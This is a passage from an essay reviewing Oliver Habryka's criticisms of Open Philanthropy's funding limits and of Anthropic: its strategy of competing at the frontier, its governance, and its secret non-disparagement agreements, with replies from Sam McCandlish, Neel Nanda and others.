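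The reader who asked for an explanation had a good point, and the comment only partly answers it. Turning away good people makes a portfolio less useful, but the portfolio is harmful only if the remaining grants do damage, and Habryka wrote little about how they did so outside policy. Even on policy, the researcher who had mentioned AI companies disagreed with him. They thought it was probably reasonable to give up some safety grants for political influence, because most of the important technical work was moving into the companies. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy's political work had also been harmful, so more influence would make things worse.

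Another LessWrong user made a more direct case for harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was then engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers. The critic argued that the grant had made OpenAI look safer than it was and had encouraged people to work there. A defender replied that the grant was meant to gain influence over OpenAI's decisions. For a few days after the board fired Altman, it looked as if this might have worked, but he soon returned and the directors most associated with safety lost their seats. If the grant did serious harm, it supports Habryka's conclusion better than most of what he wrote to Dickens.

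### The podcast

Habryka made his case at greater length in April 2025 in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He said the change came between mid-2023 and early 2024, when Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation. He argued that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project's low risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obvious at a glance. The hosts regretted that the episode was "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

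In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka said he thought Open Philanthropy's effect was bad even apart from Good Ventures' limits, though he was much less confident of that. He was correcting a listener who had taken him to mean that Open Philanthropy would make good grants if Good Ventures let it. He thought Open Philanthropy had handled the limits badly and made other serious mistakes, but he guessed that it would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky had stayed in charge.

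This is surprising from a critic of Anthropic, given that Karnofsky had just gone to work there, and it makes Habryka's views harder to dismiss as hostility to a rival camp. It also fits poorly with the OpenAI grant, which Open Philanthropy made under Karnofsky. Habryka gave a partial explanation in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who works on the funding site Manifund. He thought that people who only make grants lose touch with the work they are judging, and that Open Philanthropy had stayed on track because some of its staff, such as Karnofsky and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also did their own thinking and published it. He said that by 2026 nobody there was doing this.

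Another listener collected Moskovitz's comments from the 2024 thread and argued that Habryka's talk of reputation left out important reasons and made Moskovitz look worse than he deserved. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings while confirming the overall account. This is accurate about the blacklist, but much less so about the motive. A reader on the EA Forum thought the dispute was really a moral one, about which people and views the rationalist community tolerates, and complained that Habryka tended to treat moral objections as worries about image. Moskovitz's remarks about paying for platforms give that complaint some support.

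### A partial reversal

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy added a note to *An update from Good Ventures*, saying that Good Ventures was now willing to support work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and in a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a huge change in practice, because it was already working more with other donors.

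Habryka had argued for digital minds in particular, telling Moskovitz that an EA community which ignored the moral value of the minds it hoped to control had "pretty seriously lost its path". He got what he had asked for on digital minds. The restriction on conservative policy work, which Muehlhauser had said might change, also loosened. Open Philanthropy announced no change for the rationalist community.

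Lightcone had meanwhile turned to the public for donations in 2024 and 2025. Some of Moskovitz's money later seems to have reached Lightcone again through SFF.

By then Habryka was also unhappy with SFF, which he told Chen had become risk averse and opinionated. It had just held up fast-track grants to about 25 advocacy organisations, which he guessed were worth $3 million to $10 million. It also had a rule that could permanently bar an applicant for telling a joke in which a fictional character advocates violence. His complaint about Tallinn's fund now resembled his complaint about Moskovitz's, which suggests that additional donors would not necessarily take more risks.

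Habryka responded by trying again to build what he had wanted from Lightspeed. The new platform would be a version of the S-Process in which donors could see what another $2 million would fund before committing money. He hoped to run a first round of about $10 million in August 2026.

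## The case against Anthropic

Habryka set out his main worry about Anthropic in January 2023, in the Slack messages that explained why he was closing the offices. As he understood the plan, the company would do a lot of capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) to have "a seat at the table" when AI became really dangerous. Its leaders would then be more careful and reasonable than their rivals, and this would somehow make the difference. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but it relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only marginally better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

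Habryka's comparison of Anthropic with FTX was about his own judgement, because he had taken FTX's money despite private doubts. He was not accusing Anthropic of fraud.

### What the seat is for

In March 2023 Habryka wrote that most people at Anthropic worked on capabilities. He thought they did so partly to give the company's alignment researchers strong models to study, but more to gain legitimacy with the other AI companies and influence over them. He said this goal wasn't crazy. Another reader thought he had overlooked a simpler motive, that Anthropic wanted to build a godlike AI before anyone else.

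Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described the company's purpose differently in a July 2024 LessWrong exchange, collected under *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic exists to improve the chance that AI goes well and to "spur a race to the top on AI safety". The hope is that rivals will copy its safety practices.

The best reply to the claim that everything depends on how Anthropic's leaders behave in a crisis is that rivals may adopt similar safety rules or learn from Anthropic's alignment research. Some of the benefit would then come early and wouldn't depend on anyone's character. But for Anthropic to help overall, this copying has to do more good than the extra competition does harm, and McCandlish gave no evidence on whether it does.

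### Can outsiders check?

McCandlish also listed arrangements that are supposed to hold the leaders accountable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the company's published rules on the safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models, and employees can report breaches anonymously. One reader answered that Anthropic hadn't published enough about the Trust to show that it worked, and asked for the trust agreement.

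An Anthropic employee then explained that reports went through an outside platform to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish. Staff who didn't trust him could go to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Readers wanted a director from outside the family. The employee offered to suggest that, and added that the Trust would appoint a majority of the board from late 2024.

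These arrangements may help a worried employee, but they give outsiders little basis for judging the company. Even some of Anthropic's defenders relied on private knowledge. One commenter called it the best governed company trying to build human-level AI, though they didn't consider that a high bar. They based this judgment not on the Trust but on their opinion of Dario Amodei and other executives, which they had formed partly through personal connections. That is a good reason for the commenter to trust Anthropic, but it doesn't help readers without those connections, which was Habryka's complaint.

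Some people whose judgement Habryka respects have sided with Anthropic, including Karnofsky and Carlsmith, who both went to work there. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character. Their moves suggest that people can look closely at Anthropic and view it more favourably than Habryka does, though someone can take a job there without believing that the whole strategy is sound.

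### Another player in the race

Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could have won a lot of investment and attention by releasing it first. In an early LessWrong discussion, one reader thought Anthropic deserved a fair bit of credit for holding back. Another replied that OpenAI's employees had heard about Claude's abilities anyway, and gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. The first reader's argument still holds, because OpenAI made the decision to release ChatGPT. But if the second reader's theory is right, Anthropic sped up the race just by having a good model, which is close to what Habryka feared.

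The argument resumed in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its competitors. The forum post *Was releasing Claude-3 net-negative* complained that people were using "race dynamics" for several different mechanisms. In the usual account, better models from one company push the others to pursue more capable models at the expense of safety.

Many people had thought Anthropic meant to avoid releasing models that advanced the frontier. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 post about the model of that name, Dario Amodei had given Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post acknowledged that Anthropic had never firmly committed to this in public. A commenter on the post had asked Anthropic directly whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of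 the art. Anthropic said no, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out.

The same commenter gave the best defence of this. As they read the RSP, Anthropic decides whether to release a model based on the harm it could do, regardless of what other companies have released. Otherwise one reckless company could lower the standard for everybody. A rule based on harm does seem better than one based on how a model compares with competitors' models. But it looks bad for Anthropic that Moskovitz, an early investor who could talk to the chief executive, seems to have misunderstood something so basic. If he couldn't tell what the company had promised, Habryka had good reason to doubt that people with less access could.

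Anthropic was still one of the leading AI developers in December 2026, so its founding certainly added a strong competitor to the field. It is much harder to say whether AI would be more dangerous without it, because its engineers and investors could have joined or funded other developers.

### The non-disparagement agreements

The dispute in which Habryka had the clearest evidence began with OpenAI. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that former OpenAI employees were bound by agreements that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Willison (2024) quoted her as saying that even admitting the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), likely worth millions of dollars. *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, by Getahun, reported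 Altman's reply that OpenAI had never enforced the equity provision and that he hadn't known about it. OpenAI released some of the signatories. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which tracked who was still bound, removed Beth Barnes, the head of the evaluation group METR, from its list after she reported her release.

Around the end of June 2024, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements. He was confident, from private information he couldn't share, that it had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no case where Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad as if it had. He found this sad in a company that claimed to be accountable to its employees. Former staff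 are the people best placed to tell outsiders about the character of Anthropic's leaders, so secretly buying their silence makes that character even harder to judge.

Readers had little evidence to check the claim against. Habryka wouldn't estimate how many people had signed, or say whether his source had broken a contract by talking to him. One employee said their own contract contained no such agreement. Someone pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's staff had seen their agreement only in their exit paperwork. A researcher who had left Anthropic in June 2023 said the company had never offered them such an agreement.

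McCandlish replied in early July, and his co-founder Jack Clark confirmed on 4 July that the reply was Anthropic's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had come to see that they conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. It would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

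Habryka objected to McCandlish's word "unclear". The agreements he knew about explicitly barred signatories from mentioning them, so he called McCandlish's sentence "a straightforward lie", adding a question mark. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022, then said that he had signed such an agreement and that it was very explicit that he couldn't discuss its existence or terms. He didn't think he was the person Habryka had been referring to, which, if right, means that at least two people had signed one.

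McCandlish answered that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that everyone could now disclose theirs, whatever its terms. Habryka complained that McCandlish still hadn't said plainly that Anthropic had used such agreements. Another reader thought "unclear" was acceptable from a spokesperson and told Habryka that he had already won.

Habryka was right about the agreements, and right that "unclear" was misleading. He had less support for calling it a lie, which requires that McCandlish knew it was untrue. Nanda said it wouldn't greatly surprise him if McCandlish hadn't known that his agreement existed.

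Nanda later reported that Anthropic had released him from the whole agreement, rather than only making an exception for safety. He said its position on other former staff remained unclear. They could now say they had signed, and Anthropic had made them a promise about safety concerns, but it was not obvious what would happen to someone who wanted to call the managers incompetent, for example.

### How bad was it?

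The most detailed defence came from a startup founder who had received two template severance letters, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm. Both included a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the agreement's terms confidential. The founder also asked Claude, which estimated that 70–80% of startups would include a non-disparagement clause and 80–90% a confidentiality clause. Such letters usually go to people a company dismisses, who may have a distorted idea of why they lost their jobs, and an employer often can't answer them publicly without legal risk. Employers keep the terms confidential mainly so that other departing staff won't demand the same money.

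The founder also stressed that much less was at stake than at OpenAI. Someone who turned down an ordinary severance offer would give up a few weeks' or months' extra pay, while OpenAI's staff could have lost years of earnings that already belonged to them. Nanda himself didn't think Anthropic had acted that badly.

This is a good argument that nobody at Anthropic needed to have bad intentions, but a weaker defence of the secrecy. Another commenter understood why a company might pay a dismissed employee not to complain about the dismissal, but thought a much narrower contract would be enough. It could let the person say "I signed an agreement" and criticise the company years later over something it had done in public. A third reader would have judged Anthropic more harshly if its leaders had asked for the clauses, or had insisted on them when an employee objected. Nobody in the thread established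 whether they had done either.

The timing is also awkward for Anthropic. It began changing its agreements about two weeks after the news about OpenAI, but said nothing publicly for another month, until Habryka pressed it to. One reader thought it should have spoken up in May. Still, Anthropic did change the agreements before Habryka wrote anything, and a co-founder answered for them on LessWrong and asked readers to "keep up the pressure".

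### Was he too pessimistic?

In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works with Habryka at Lightcone, wrote that some of Habryka's concerns had been "overly paranoid". Habryka asked for examples. He felt he had, if anything, been too optimistic, and mentioned that he had recently given only a 50% chance that SPARC, the summer programme, would lose its funding. Arnold replied that he had been thinking more of predictions about Anthropic. Habryka said those hadn't been pessimistic enough either, although most of the evidence wasn't in yet, and suggested it might be a good time to make bets.

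Arnold could think of one prediction about Anthropic that seemed false and too dark, but he didn't want to argue about it and didn't say what it was. He agreed that overall Habryka had more often been "not paranoid enough". He was more concerned that, because of the uncertainty, people couldn't tell how suspicious to be, and the few who kept raising concerns got little thanks and a lot of pushback.

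Another commenter did give a checkable example, a theory of conspiratorial behaviour that Habryka had once thought 20–25% likely. Habryka's reply shows that the theory concerned Altman's firing in November 2023 and a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic. He agreed that it seemed mostly wrong, but said he had received only one or two bits of evidence against it. Each bit halves the odds, so by my arithmetic he should still have thought it 6–14% likely. He added that if the board had succeeded in keeping Altman out, he would have put the chance of a merger at 5–10%.

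Part of the theory was true. Celis's *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* quoted a news report that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies. Amodei declined. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the approach, later testified that making Amodei chief executive was worth considering among difficult options, according to AIChief's *OpenAI board eyed Anthropic merger during the blip*.

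None of this shows that the board fired Altman to bring about a merger. A LessWrong commenter argued at the time that directors with such a plan would first have collected more evidence against Altman and made friends among the staff, and that the board looked much more like it was improvising. The commenter still put the probability that the merger had been the plan at about 14%, partly because Habryka's cynicism had "a somewhat good track record recently". Amodei's refusal to merge counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company that wanted power above all else might have accepted.

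Habryka's other claims about Anthropic are harder to judge. He was right about the secret agreements, but he was reporting something he already knew. His remark that he had not been pessimistic enough is too vague to test. In 2023 he worried that he couldn't tell Anthropic's leaders from FTX's. Nothing like FTX's fraud had come to light at Anthropic by December 2026, but he hadn't predicted that it would. One mostly wrong theory, which he never thought likely, is not enough to show whether he is too pessimistic about the company.

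### Criticism from the other side

Some of Anthropic's critics consider Habryka too accommodating. On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long LessWrong post that called Anthropic untrustworthy and asked its staff to consider stopping work on capabilities. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought "untrustworthy" was too crude to be useful without a comparison to other AI companies or to companies in general. He advised people to treat the post as a collection of links. Samin answered that a system with many parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole. Another reader rejected the idea that Anthropic was deceptive, arguing that a conspiracy would be hard to keep going there because so many of its staff had quit OpenAI in protest at that sort of conduct.

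Ngo also mentioned what he considered an unfair earlier attack by Samin on Habryka. Habryka is a friend of Ngo's, and Ngo had recently given money to his organisation.

Samin (2025), in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, had told readers on 2 November not to fund Lightcone. He wrote the post while attending Inkhaven, Lightcone's residency for people who want to publish every day. Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman as a speaker, and Habryka had told Samin that he would let AI companies rent the venue to recruit capabilities researchers, perhaps at a higher price. Samin knew donors who regretted their gifts when they heard this, because they had thought they were paying for a place that helped humanity survive.

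Habryka replied that this was "technically true", but that everything depended on the price. He had in mind three or four times the normal rate, or more, which might cover a large part of Lightcone's costs for many months. At a high enough price, he argued, the companies would almost certainly lose more than they gained. I'm not convinced, because a company that paid four times the normal rate would presumably expect the event to be worth it. The better defence is that the good Lightcone did with the money might outweigh the harm from the recruiting, but Habryka distrusts that kind of reasoning when AI companies use it.

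Samin's more personal charge concerned information he had given Habryka about the plans of a third party whom Habryka disliked. Samin had hoped that Habryka and the third party would coordinate, and afterwards asked Habryka to use the information only for that purpose. Habryka replied a week later with a message that began "lol, no" and said he had already told some people. In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, a revised version of the post, the charge became that Habryka might use what he learned on shared projects against other participants.

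Habryka said that Samin had asked for much more than confidentiality. As he understood it, Samin had asked him, only after sharing the information, never to let it affect his plans in a way that hurt the third party. Habryka said he would keep something secret if asked afterward, provided he would have agreed to do so beforehand, and that he had been treating this information as sensitive. He thought Samin had written the post in retaliation. Pace confirmed that Habryka keeps many secrets, including some from Pace.

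One reader was still a little more wary of talking freely around Habryka. Habryka told him not to conclude much from a single refusal, but defended the principle behind it. He believed that restrictions on sharing information had caused most of the major failures in his community in recent years, and he wanted people who asked for secrecy to understand how much harm it does.
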